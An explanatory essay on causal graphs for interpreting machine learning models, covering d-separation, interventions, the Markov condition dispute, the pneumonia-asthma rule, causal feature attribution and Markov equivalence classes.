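# Justifying causal graph assumptions used to interpret machine learning models

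## What a causal graph assumes

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow stands for the direct influence of one variable on another. The biologist Sewall Wright developed such diagrams in the 1920s, and epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists now use them to state their assumptions about how their data arose. People also use them to interpret machine learning. They start from a fitted model, which is a trained function that turns inputs into a prediction, and draw a causal graph to explain how its predictions vary with its inputs. They often draw the graph only after training, in which case its assumptions played no part in the fitting and need to be justified separately.

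Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recount a case from medicine. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported several models that predict which patients with pneumonia will die. One algorithm, which produces rules, arrived at the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die than others. The reason lay in hospital policy. Staff sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. As a diagram, that explanation is

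asthma → intensive care → survival

The intensive care explanation is a good one, but it came from somebody who knew the hospital, not from the algorithm. The algorithm's rule only links asthma to survival. Somebody who knew less might have drawn asthma → milder disease → survival, which fits the rule just as well and would be a reason to send asthmatics home. What would justify choosing the diagram that includes intensive care?

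Any answer has to distinguish the prediction from the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie write the outcome as Y = f(X, ε), where X is the inputs, ε is random noise and f is what they call the law of nature. Training produces another function, g, whose value g(x) is the prediction. The function g may predict deaths very well under the hospital's present policy but poorly under a different one. An explanation after fitting leaves g unchanged and adds an account of why g(x) is high or low. In the pneumonia case, this account is about patients and wards, and a causal graph makes it precise enough for others to dispute.

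### Arrows and the factorisation

A directed graph consists of a set of variables and a set of ordered pairs of those variables, each drawn as an arrow. It is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The terms for relations between variables come from family trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls X a parent of Y when an arrow runs from X to Y, and Y a descendant of X when following the arrows leads from X to Y. By convention, every variable is also a descendant of itself.

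An arrow represents a direct cause, and whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. In a graph of only asthma and survival, an arrow from asthma to survival is correct for this hospital, since asthma improved a patient's chances through the admission policy. If intensive care is added to the graph, the same arrow represents only the effect of asthma that does not pass through intensive care. Zhao and Hastie note that asthmatics may run a much higher risk without hospital treatment, so the arrow probably belongs in the larger graph too, but there it represents a harmful effect.

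A DAG also restricts the probability distribution of its variables. Write pa(vᵢ) for the values of the parents of the variable Vᵢ. The joint distribution then breaks up, or factorises, into one term for each variable:

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | pa(v₁)) × … × p(vₙ | pa(vₙ))

The variables can be ordered so that causes precede effects. Probability theory alone lets us write their joint distribution as p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × p(v₃ | v₁, v₂) × …, with each term conditional on all the earlier variables. The graph also lets us condition each variable on its parents alone.

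An unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables, here asthma, intensive care and survival, takes seven numbers to specify. The diagram asthma → intensive care → survival takes five: one for how common asthma is, two for the chance of intensive care with and without asthma, and two for the chance of survival with and without intensive care. It needs two fewer numbers because it assumes that, among patients who received the same care, asthma makes no difference to survival. Adding a direct arrow from asthma to survival brings the count back to seven. Every distribution over the three variables then factorises as the graph requires, so no set of records, however large, could contradict the graph.

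### Reading independences off the graph

The rule for finding all the independences that a graph implies is d-separation. It rests on three small arrangements of variables.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are usually associated, and they become independent once B is held fixed. The pneumonia diagram is a chain. In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. Age gives people grey hair and also makes pneumonia more dangerous, so grey hair predicts death in the population as a whole but not among patients of the same age. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent but become associated once B is held fixed.

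Colliders surprise most people. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have asthma and 200 have a severe infection. Neither condition affects the other, and the hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Admission is then a collider, because both conditions cause it.

| Group | People | With a severe infection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents with asthma | 100 | 20 | 20% |
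| All residents without asthma | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Admitted patients with asthma | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Admitted patients without asthma | 180 | 180 | 100% |

Asthma and infection are unrelated among all residents, but they are strongly negatively associated among hospital patients, because a patient without asthma must have had some other reason for being there. Although asthma has protected nobody, a model trained only on this hospital's records would treat it as a sign of mild illness, and doing so would improve the model's predictions. This is a third possible explanation for a rule like the one about pneumonia, and it involves neither intensive care nor any benefit from asthma. The rule alone is not enough to determine which of the three explanations is correct.

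In a larger graph, a path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, regardless of the arrows' directions. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. Descendants of a collider matter because they carry information about it. For example, an analyst who looks only at people with a hospital bill is in effect looking only at people the hospital admitted.

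The same variable can be the middle of a fork on one path and a collider on another. In an example graph from Zhao and Hastie, the paths between X₁ and Y include X₁ ← X₄ → Y and X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y. Holding X₄ fixed blocks the short path but opens the long one, so an analyst who controls for X₄ alone removes one misleading association and introduces another. Also controlling for X₃ or X₅ blocks the long path again. Controlling for everything in the dataset is common but has no general justification, and only the graph shows where it does harm.

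### Two readings of the same arrows

Factorisation and d-separation concern the pattern of dependence in observed data. Someone can use a DAG only as a compact list of independences, without believing that any of its arrows represents a causal effect. The direction of an arrow may then mean nothing. The graphs X → Y and Y → X both allow every distribution over X and Y, and larger graphs can also imply the same independences even though some of their arrows point in different directions.

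The causal reading adds a claim about what would happen if somebody changed something. Zhao and Hastie illustrate it with a student's grade, which in their example depends on the hours she studied plus some noise:

Grade = α + β × (Hours studied) + ε

In a causal equation that gives a student's grade in terms of the hours she studies, the coefficient β means that if she studies one more hour, by choice or because her parents make her, her grade rises by β on average. A teacher who knows only the grades can use a regression to estimate the hours. That regression may predict well, but giving students extra points won't change how long they studied. Both equations describe the same data, but only the equation for the grade still holds when someone intervenes.

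Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop causal graphs, writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines X, so on the graph it cuts the arrows into X and leaves the others alone. In the factorisation, the term for X disappears and the other terms stay as they were:

p(v | do(X = x)) = product of p(vᵢ | pa(vᵢ)) over every variable except X, with X equal to x throughout

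This formula, called the truncated factorisation, expresses the causal content of the graph. It assumes that intervening on X would leave the remaining terms unchanged, which the observed distribution does not imply.

Setting a variable and observing it can give different probabilities for an outcome, even when the graph is simple. In an example from the lecture notes *Graphical modelling*, a quarter of students have a background trait that is associated with attending catch-up lectures and also affects a later yes-or-no result. Among students who attend, the chance of a "yes" is 1/2 without the trait and 3/4 with it. If the university forces everyone to attend, the overall chance is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56%. Among students who attend voluntarily, it is 7/12, or about 58%, because a third of them have the trait. A stronger link between the trait and attendance would widen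 the gap.

If the hospital places every pneumonia patient on an ordinary ward, the truncated factorisation for the graph with a direct arrow from asthma to survival gives p(asthma) × p(survival | asthma, ordinary ward). The admission policy drops out, as it should, but the formula still requires the survival rate of asthmatics on an ordinary ward. If staff always followed their policy, the records contain no such patients. The graph shows that this rate is needed but does not provide its value.

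The statistician Philip Dawid has long warned against moving from the independence reading to the causal one. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) observes that these graphs appear to offer a way to draw causal conclusions from independences in purely observational data, and argues that the practice needs more explicit justification than it usually gets. He wants to separate formal causal language cleanly from intuitive causal assumptions. The warning applies directly to graphs drawn after fitting. An analyst may confirm every independence that a graph implies and still have no grounds for believing what it implies about interventions.

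Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, compares several things that a DAG can represent and finds that the cleanest is an "augmented" DAG, which includes nodes for interventions. In the student example, this adds a node with an arrow into hours studied. The node is idle when students choose their own hours, and otherwise it holds the number of hours that somebody imposes. The lack of an arrow from this node to the grade means that five hours of study lead to the same distribution of grades whether the student or her parents chose them. Stating the assumption explicitly opens it to challenge, and it is surely false for some students. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, considers the framework that Dawid set out in 2021 to be compatible in many respects with ordinary causal graphs, so the disagreement seems to be less about results than about how explicitly the notation should show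 the analyst's assumptions.

### Equations, noise and two conditions

A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable, Vᵢ = fᵢ(pa(Vᵢ), Uᵢ), and a probability distribution for the noise terms. The noise term Uᵢ represents all the causes of Vᵢ that are not in the graph. An arrow runs from one variable to another exactly when the first appears in the equation for the second, so the equations determine the graph but not vice versa.

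The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas grill to show how such a model works, leaving out the noise for simplicity. The flame equals the gas level, from 0 to 3, multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well done it is. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. An intervention that sets the flame to low replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changing the flame affects only its descendants.

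One can also use the equations to ask about individual cases, such as whether a patient who went without a drug and did not recover would have recovered with it. To find out, one uses what happened to her to narrow down the values of her noise terms, replaces the equation for treatment so that she takes the drug, and computes her outcome again. The graph and the probabilities are not generally enough for this, because different equations can produce the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for her.

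Two conditions connect a graph to data. The Markov condition is that every independence the graph implies by d-separation holds in the distribution that generates the data. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that an acyclic structural causal model satisfies the condition if its noise terms are independent of one another. In practice, whether they are independent depends on what the graph leaves out. If two variables share a hidden common cause, their noise terms will normally be associated, and the theorem no longer applies.

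The condition can also fail because of how an analyst defines the variables. The Encyclopedia gives the example of three unrelated quantities X, Y and Z, from which an analyst computes U = X + Y and W = Y + Z. U and W are associated, although neither causes the other. Tables of model inputs often contain such columns, for instance two risk scores that both use age. Coarse recording has a similar effect. If Z is a common cause of X and Y, and the data show only whether Z was high or low, X and Y will generally remain associated among cases with the same recorded value of Z.

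A causal graph can also go wrong by using a measured variable in place of the real intermediate cause. The blog post *Statins and the causal Markov property* (2013) describes growing doubt about whether statins prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL cholesterol, partly because another drug, ezetimibe, lowers it without the same benefit. The chain statin → cholesterol → heart disease implies, testably, that statin use won't predict heart disease once the achieved cholesterol level is held fixed. The post argues that all of a statin's potential effects pass through the degree to which the drug inhibits a particular enzyme, which is not in the graph. With cholesterol in its place, statin use may still predict heart disease at a fixed cholesterol level.

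Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. The Markov condition lets an analyst infer independence in the data from d-separation in the graph, and faithfulness lets the analyst infer d-separation from independence. Faithfulness can fail when two influences happen to cancel.

### Missing arrows

The missing arrows in a causal graph usually deserve more suspicion than the arrows that critics tend to point at. A missing arrow from X to Y assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero, whereas an arrow permits an effect of any size, including one too small to notice. Under the Markov condition alone, an arrow does not even require X and Y to be associated, because a graph with an arrow between them implies no independence between them that the data could violate. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*,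 the book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines that set out much of this theory, has a separate axiom of minimality, which rules out arrows that the graph could lose without violating the Markov condition but still leaves the size of the effect open.

A plain DAG also lacks double-headed arrows, which some graphs use to mark a hidden common cause of two variables. By the Encyclopedia's convention, the absence of such an arrow means that no hidden common cause exists. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so someone who draws a plain DAG with 12 arrows among them has claimed that 33 pairs have no direct influence in either direction, and that none of the 45 pairs shares a cause outside the graph.

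Zhao and Hastie's analysis of Boston house prices shows how much can depend on the arrows a graph leaves out. They trained three models to predict the median house price in 506 suburban areas from air pollution, crime, the number of rooms and other features, and asked whether the change in predictions with pollution could be interpreted as pollution's effect on price. To interpret it this way, they assumed that pollution causes none of the other predictors, and that those predictors account for every common cause of pollution and price. They thought the assumption about pollution quite reasonable, and added in a footnote that all the structural assumptions in their real examples rest only on their own "subjective judgment". Few people who draw such graphs say this openly. But the assumption about pollution looks doubtful for at least one predictor, the share of poorer residents, because dirty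 air may change who chooses to live in an area.

### The dispute over the Markov condition

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the Markov condition can fail even after an analyst has added any hidden causes and fixed badly chosen variables, because some causes work by chance. Her best-known example is a chemical factory. When the factory runs, it succeeds in making its product 80% of the time, and whenever it makes the product it also makes a pollutant. Neither the product nor the pollutant causes the other, so the graph is a fork with the factory in the middle. The Markov condition then requires the product and pollutant to be independent whenever the factory is running, which would make them appear together 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, but they actually appear together 80% of the time.

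Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, reply that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the condition. Roughly, they reason that once all the parents of a variable X are fixed, any remaining variation in X works like an intervention on X. If Y still varies with X, then changing X changes Y, and X is a cause of Y after all. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, add that violations would amount to spontaneous correlations, which most people do not expect to find. Defenders of the condition also tend to say that the leftover association in the factory example would vanish if the graph recorded whether the reaction had taken place, and not just whether the factory was running. Cartwright can answer that, by stipulation, her example has nothing finer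 to record.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in the original proof and restated its central argument, and they still doubted that the condition typically fails for chance by-products like the factory's. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still calls the proof invalid. She also objects that its premise requires only that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, not, as advertised, that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, agrees that the argument is invalid as it stands, but thinks that a reformulated premise repairs it without adding much insight.

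Whether nature contains truly chancy common causes probably matters little to someone defending a graph of patients or house prices. The most convincing examples come from quantum physics, where measurements on two separated particles can be perfectly correlated although no local common cause explains the correlation. The factory example still matters, because coarse data produce the same pattern whichever side is right. If a dataset records only whether the plant was running, product and pollutant will stay associated within each recorded value, and an analyst who assumes the Markov condition will wrongly infer that one causes the other or that they share a second, hidden cause.

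## Choosing what the graph describes: the world, the inputs and outputs, or the model's internal parts

An analyst who accepts the Markov condition still has to decide what the graph describes. An arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death could be a claim about patients or about a computer program that scores them, and the two claims need different evidence. Testing the claim about patients requires a clinical trial or an adequate substitute. An analyst can check the claim about the program in a few minutes by changing the asthma entry, running the program again and seeing whether the score changes.

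People who interpret fitted models draw graphs of at least four things.

| Target | What an arrow means | Who can intervene | What would show an arrow false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process that produced the data | Changing one variable in the world would change another, with the other variables in the graph held fixed | Whoever controls the real system, such as a hospital that sets its own admission policy; sometimes nobody | An experiment, or a good substitute for one, in which the second variable does not respond |
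| The map from inputs to prediction | Changing a value fed into the model can change the prediction while the other inputs stay fixed | Anyone who can run the model | Proof that the prediction ignores that input at every setting of the others |
| Human-readable features together with the prediction | Between features, an influence in the world; into the prediction, a response of the model when the feature changes | Someone who can change the real object, or edit its picture or text convincingly, and then run the model | Changing the feature alone and finding that the variable at the arrow's head does not respond |
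| The model's internal components | Changing the value that one part computes can change the value of another part | Anyone who can read and overwrite the model's internal values | Overwriting the first value, in every relevant context, and finding that the second never changes |

When the graph describes how a model's inputs determine its prediction, an arrow from an input to the prediction is easier to confirm than to rule out. Two runs that differ only in that input and give different predictions are enough to confirm it. Ruling it out requires showing that changing the input never changes the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs, either by checking every case or by examining the model's formula.

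A causal graph of features that people can name mixes claims about how the model reaches its predictions with claims about the world. For example, a program that identifies birds in photographs takes pixels as input, but its users want to talk about beaks and wings. An arrow from wing colour to the prediction summarises how wing colour affects the program's output through thousands of pixels. If the same graph has an arrow from species to wing colour, that arrow is a claim about birds.

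Of the three options, the model's internal components offer the best access. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this access to being able to record and alter a brain's activity without restriction, and say that only the computation required limits it. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a component. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that single artificial neurons are often poor units for explaining what a network does, so researchers look for larger patterns and circuits.

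### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, traces the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia to a mid-1990s project. The project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team considered them too dangerous to use on patients. A less accurate system that learned readable rules had produced the asthma rule, and the team reasoned that the networks must have learned it too, perhaps with other patterns that nobody could see. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct the mistake by changing one weight.

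Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model adds up a score for each input and for ten pairs of inputs, then converts the total into a probability of death. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The claim "asthma lowers the prediction" is true of the map from inputs to prediction, and anyone can verify it directly by looking up asthma's score, which is negative.

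"Asthma protects pneumonia patients" is false in the sense that mattered to the project. The project's purpose was to decide which patients to keep out of hospital, and asthmatics kept out would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The model could not represent this because intensive care is not among its 46 inputs. A graph of the model's inputs and output therefore has no node for the treatment that explains the asthmatics' lower risk.

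Doctors gave that explanation after the model was fitted, so the famous diagram of the asthma case was itself drawn after fitting. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), describes how the team asked the doctors about the rule at a project meeting. After thinking it over, the doctors said it was "probably" a true pattern. Besides intensive care, they suggested that asthmatics may do better because they pay closer attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This adds another route, asthma → earlier treatment → survival, and the rule doesn't show how much of the benefit came by each.

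Caruana and colleagues propose repairing their model by deleting the asthma score or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either edit immediately changes the model's graph but does nothing to patients. Choosing between them requires knowledge of patients, and the hospital's own records would probably count against both, because the lower risk among asthma patients in those records is real. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but say it needs investigation. Cancer raised the predicted risk, which they find easy to believe, but nothing in the model shows that the cancer score is more trustworthy than the chest pain score.

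Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the scores of the remaining features, because the features are correlated. Such a change would not affect how dangerous pneumonia is to asthmatics.

A model can even depend on an input that has no association with the outcome. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of a loan default model that uses age only to remove its effects from other, more informative inputs. The arrow from age to the prediction is correct, even though age by itself does not help predict who will default. They complain that AI explanation methods explain the model by default, not the world, and that users often confuse the two. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a chain in which the explanation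 approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. A perfect explanation of the pneumonia model would therefore reproduce its error about asthma.

### Inputs that anyone can set

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a graph describing the map from inputs to prediction does not need any arrows among the features. They represent each feature by two variables, its true value for the patient or applicant and the value entered into the algorithm. The second normally copies the first, but someone can enter a different number without changing the true value.

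Setting an input in this way cuts its link to the true feature and leaves the other inputs copying theirs. Write g for the fitted function, X_T for the inputs that the analyst sets to the values x_T, and X_R for the rest. The average prediction after the intervention is then

E[g(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[g(x_T, X_R)]

where X_R keeps its usual joint distribution. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. The true features may influence one another in any way at all. The outcome may even cause the features, as when a model predicts an infection from the fever that the infection produced.

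In the pneumonia model's records, a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen usually means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Entering 0 lowers the predicted risk. This is a correct statement about the model's input, but it does not imply that skipping the blood test makes patients safer. Caruana and colleagues think that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

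Janzing and colleagues also show that observing inputs instead of setting them can give credit to an input the model ignores. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose that both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. Among cases where x₂ is 1, the average prediction is 1. If someone sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as usual, the average stays at 1/2, as it should, because x₂ has no effect on the prediction. Shapley attribution, a common way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, gives x₂ half the credit if it uses the observed averages and none if it uses the interventional ones.

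The usual objection to setting inputs freely is that it creates impossible cases, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that this dispute continues, with Aas, Jullum and Løland objecting, against Janzing and colleagues, that highly correlated features can receive implausibly large attributions. The objection seems fair as a point about usefulness, but a fitted function still returns a prediction for the impossible case, so a correct description of the function has to include that prediction, even though it matters only if someone will ask for it.

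In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) use a similar-looking graph but rely on a riskier assumption. They draw the features as parents of the prediction and assume that no feature influences another, so any correlation between features must come from variables outside the graph. They admit that this loses some generality, but argue that the true relations are usually unknown. That is a good reason to make no claim about these relations, as Janzing and colleagues do, but a weaker reason to claim that there are none, since salary, for example, probably influences savings.

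### When arrows among the features matter

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, treat the inputs and the real features as the same, because they think people who ask for an explanation usually have the real features in mind. They imagine a model that takes season and temperature as inputs but uses only temperature to predict bicycle rentals. An explanation based on inputs alone would be the same for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. Heskes and colleagues want the explanation to reflect that 13°C is warm for winter but cool for autumn, so they add an arrow from season to temperature and give season credit for its indirect effect on the prediction.

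Heskes and colleagues then reverse the example. A model of hotel occupancy uses only the season and ignores the temperature. Changing the temperature would not change the season, so the temperature gets no credit. They give both cases the same joint distribution of features and the same form of fitted function, so the explanations differ only because the causal arrow points the other way. This sensitivity to the arrow makes their method informative, but also vulnerable to a wrong causal assumption. Few people will dispute that seasons affect temperature, but the paper also discusses obesity and sleep apnoea, which might share a genetic cause or might each make the other worse. The credit given to obesity therefore depends on a medical question that researchers cannot answer from the fitted model.

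A question can also concern the prediction and still require arrows among features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a woman or man with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 who applies for a loan. The lender's program computes

salary + 5 × balance − $225,000

and approves the loan if the result is positive. Here it is −$25,000. Looking only at the inputs, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then brings $3,000 in extra savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of about 13% takes the applicant to the threshold, where the inputs alone suggested a third.

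Both answers describe the same program correctly. An applicant who lied about her salary on the form would be intervening on an input, and she would have to claim $100,000. An honest applicant would be intervening on her actual salary, which would also change her bank balance. The analyst therefore has to ask where the change would take place, as well as whether the question is about the model or the world.

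Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and support this with two experiments. For a bank's decisions, they want attributions that are true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. Following the ranking that treated inputs as freely settable reduced the predicted odds of default much more than following the ranking based on observed associations. This is a good test of which inputs drive the model's predictions, but a less convincing test of what would help applicants, because each change left the other features fixed, and Karimi and colleagues say that real changes often affect other features too.

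For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer attributions that are true to the data. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The model they fitted tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Attributions based on observed associations spread credit across the group, so they recovered more of the 40 genes. A model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, explained by setting its inputs freely, did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the association-based attributions took hours.

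"True to the data" is a slightly misleading name, because it means respecting the correlations in the data and not the causal graph behind them. In another example, a model that predicts death within five years does not use body mass index, but the index still receives credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. Spreading credit may be sensible when a laboratory wants a list of genes to test, but it does not identify which gene in a correlated group affects the drug response. The simulation also contained no hidden common cause of genes and response that could have misled the method. There is a good case for putting arrows among features when the question is about the world, but it is a case for using a causal graph, which observed correlations do not provide.

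*FADO* (2026) distinguishes the features that a model uses from the features that a user should intervene on. It treats differences between the two sets as a warning that non-causal associations may be driving the predictions.

### Whether a fitted model contains causes

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues against describing anything in a fitted model as a cause. Training fits a function to pairs of inputs and outcomes, and explanation methods try to reveal how that function behaves. A function is a mathematical object, so its inputs do not cause its output, just as 2 and 2 do not cause 4. He also argues that a program is a specification that many different machines can run, so it is not identical with any of the physical processes that run it. On this view, the arrow from asthma to the predicted risk is not, strictly speaking, causal.

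Buijsman grants that a model's output would have been different if its input had been different. He removes the word "cause" from the conditions that the philosopher James Woodward sets for an intervention on X that tests its effect on Y. The intervention must change X, override whatever else normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to anything else that affects Y. Changing one input of a fitted model can meet all these conditions. He therefore accepts the equations of structural causal models as a tool for explaining predictions, though not as a description of causes.

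Causal direction is harder for Buijsman to justify. An equation can be read in either direction, and some explanation methods start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it, which gives a true statement from output to input. Buijsman bases the direction on the order of execution. Any implementation reads the input before it computes the output, and overwriting the output does not change the input.

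One could object that a running program is a physical process. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that feeding a mammogram into a neural network, and the operations of each layer, are causal processes. He agrees that these processes take place on the chip but denies that an explanation of the model is about them, since what the chip does matches the function only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

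Geiger and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that explaining a computation is a form of causal explanation, though they acknowledge that some philosophers reject it. For them, a program becomes a causal model once someone chooses its variables and the allowed interventions. A physical system runs the program if interventions on the system and on the program have matching results, a relation they call causal abstraction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and defines the study of networks' internal mechanisms as a search for explanations that refer to real physical entities and causal processes. Rabiza also treats networks as mechanisms with causally relevant parts, but he regards those parts as independent of the material that realises them, so his view is closer to Buijsman's than his vocabulary suggests.

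The dispute probably makes little difference to how to test a graph of a model. Both sides would change the same inputs, observe the same outputs and draw the arrows in the same direction. Buijsman relies on physical implementations for that direction. The dispute does matter when the installed program behaves differently from the fitted function. If a hospital's software passes age and heart rate to the model in the wrong order, a graph of the function is still correct, but it does not correctly explain why the hospital sent a particular patient home, because it omits the software that swapped the two numbers.

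## Why observed associations do not determine the graph

An arrow between two real-world variables is usually harder to check than an arrow into a prediction, because the analyst often has only the past observations used to train the model. Several graphs can fit those observations perfectly and still imply different effects for the same intervention.

### Three graphs for one set of correlations

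Suppose a survey scores many people on poor sleep (X), stress (Z) and headaches (Y). The scores are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.8 between poor sleep and stress, 0.5 between stress and headaches, and 0.4 between poor sleep and headaches. Because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, X and Y are independent given Z. Among people with the same stress score, poor sleepers have no more headaches on average than good sleepers.

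Perhaps poor sleep causes stress, and stress causes headaches. Perhaps stress causes both of the others. Or perhaps headaches cause stress, which then ruins people's sleep. As structural causal models with independent Gaussian noise, these accounts are:

- chain, X → Z → Y: Z = 0.8X + noise, Y = 0.5Z + noise
- fork, X ← Z → Y: X = 0.8Z + noise, Y = 0.5Z + noise
- reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y: Z = 0.5Y + noise, X = 0.8Z + noise

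Each noise term has the variance that brings its variable's total variance to 1. In the chain, the noise variance is 0.36 for stress and 0.75 for headaches. All three models then produce exactly the correlations in the survey. Means, variances and correlations completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the models produce the same distribution, and surveying another million people would not distinguish them.

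An intervention on X would distinguish the chain (X → Z → Y) from the fork (X ← Z → Y). In the chain, raising X by one unit raises Z by 0.8, which raises Y by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the fork, the same intervention cuts the arrow from Z into X and leaves Z and Y unchanged.

| Graph | Change in Y when someone raises X by 1 | Change in Y when someone raises Z by 1 | Best prediction of Y from X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
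| Chain, X → Z → Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5Z |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5Z |
| Reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y | 0 | 0 | 0.5Z |

A clinic that wants to reduce headaches should treat either sleep or stress if the chain is correct, only stress if the fork is correct, and neither if the reversed chain is correct.

The last column is the relevant one for interpreting a fitted model. With enough data, a flexible model trained to predict headaches from the other two scores will learn g(x, z) = 0.5z and account for 25% of the variance in headaches, whichever graph is true. Its accuracy on new people from the same population will also be the same under all three graphs. So an analyst who draws the chain to explain even an excellent model cannot cite the model's accuracy as evidence for the chain.

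Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about the internals of language models. Suppose some activations in a network accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. The activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both. The observed association is consistent with either explanation.

The survey does rule out some graphs. If poor sleep and headaches both caused stress and had no other connection, stress would be a collider, and poor sleep and headaches would be uncorrelated in the population as a whole. Their observed correlation is 0.4. In a sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The collider graph also implies a strong negative correlation, about −0.77, among people with the same stress score, but the survey shows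 none.

### Which graphs fit equally well

The tie between the chain and the fork does not depend on the numbers or on the Gaussian shape. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, derive it from Bayes' rule. The chain factorises as p(x) × p(z | x) × p(y | z), and since

p(x) × p(z | x) = p(x, z) = p(z) × p(x | z)

any distribution that factorises along the chain also factorises along the fork. The same step applied to Z and Y gives the reversed chain. It fails for the collider, whose factorisation p(x) × p(y) × p(z | x, y) starts from the independence of X and Y.

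Their general theorem is that two DAGs of any size over the same variables imply the same independences if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider A → B ← C is unshielded if no arrow joins A and C. Recent work such as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls the adjacencies the skeleton and the unshielded colliders v-structures. All the DAGs that match in both respects form a Markov equivalence class.

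Three variables are few enough to count by hand.

| Arrows in the graph | DAGs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

With two arrows, there are three choices for the middle variable and four ways to point the arrows. For each middle variable, one of the four makes a collider, which forms a class by itself, and the other three (the chain, the fork and the reversed chain) share a class. With three arrows, every pair is adjacent, so no collider is unshielded and all six graphs fall into one class that implies no independence.

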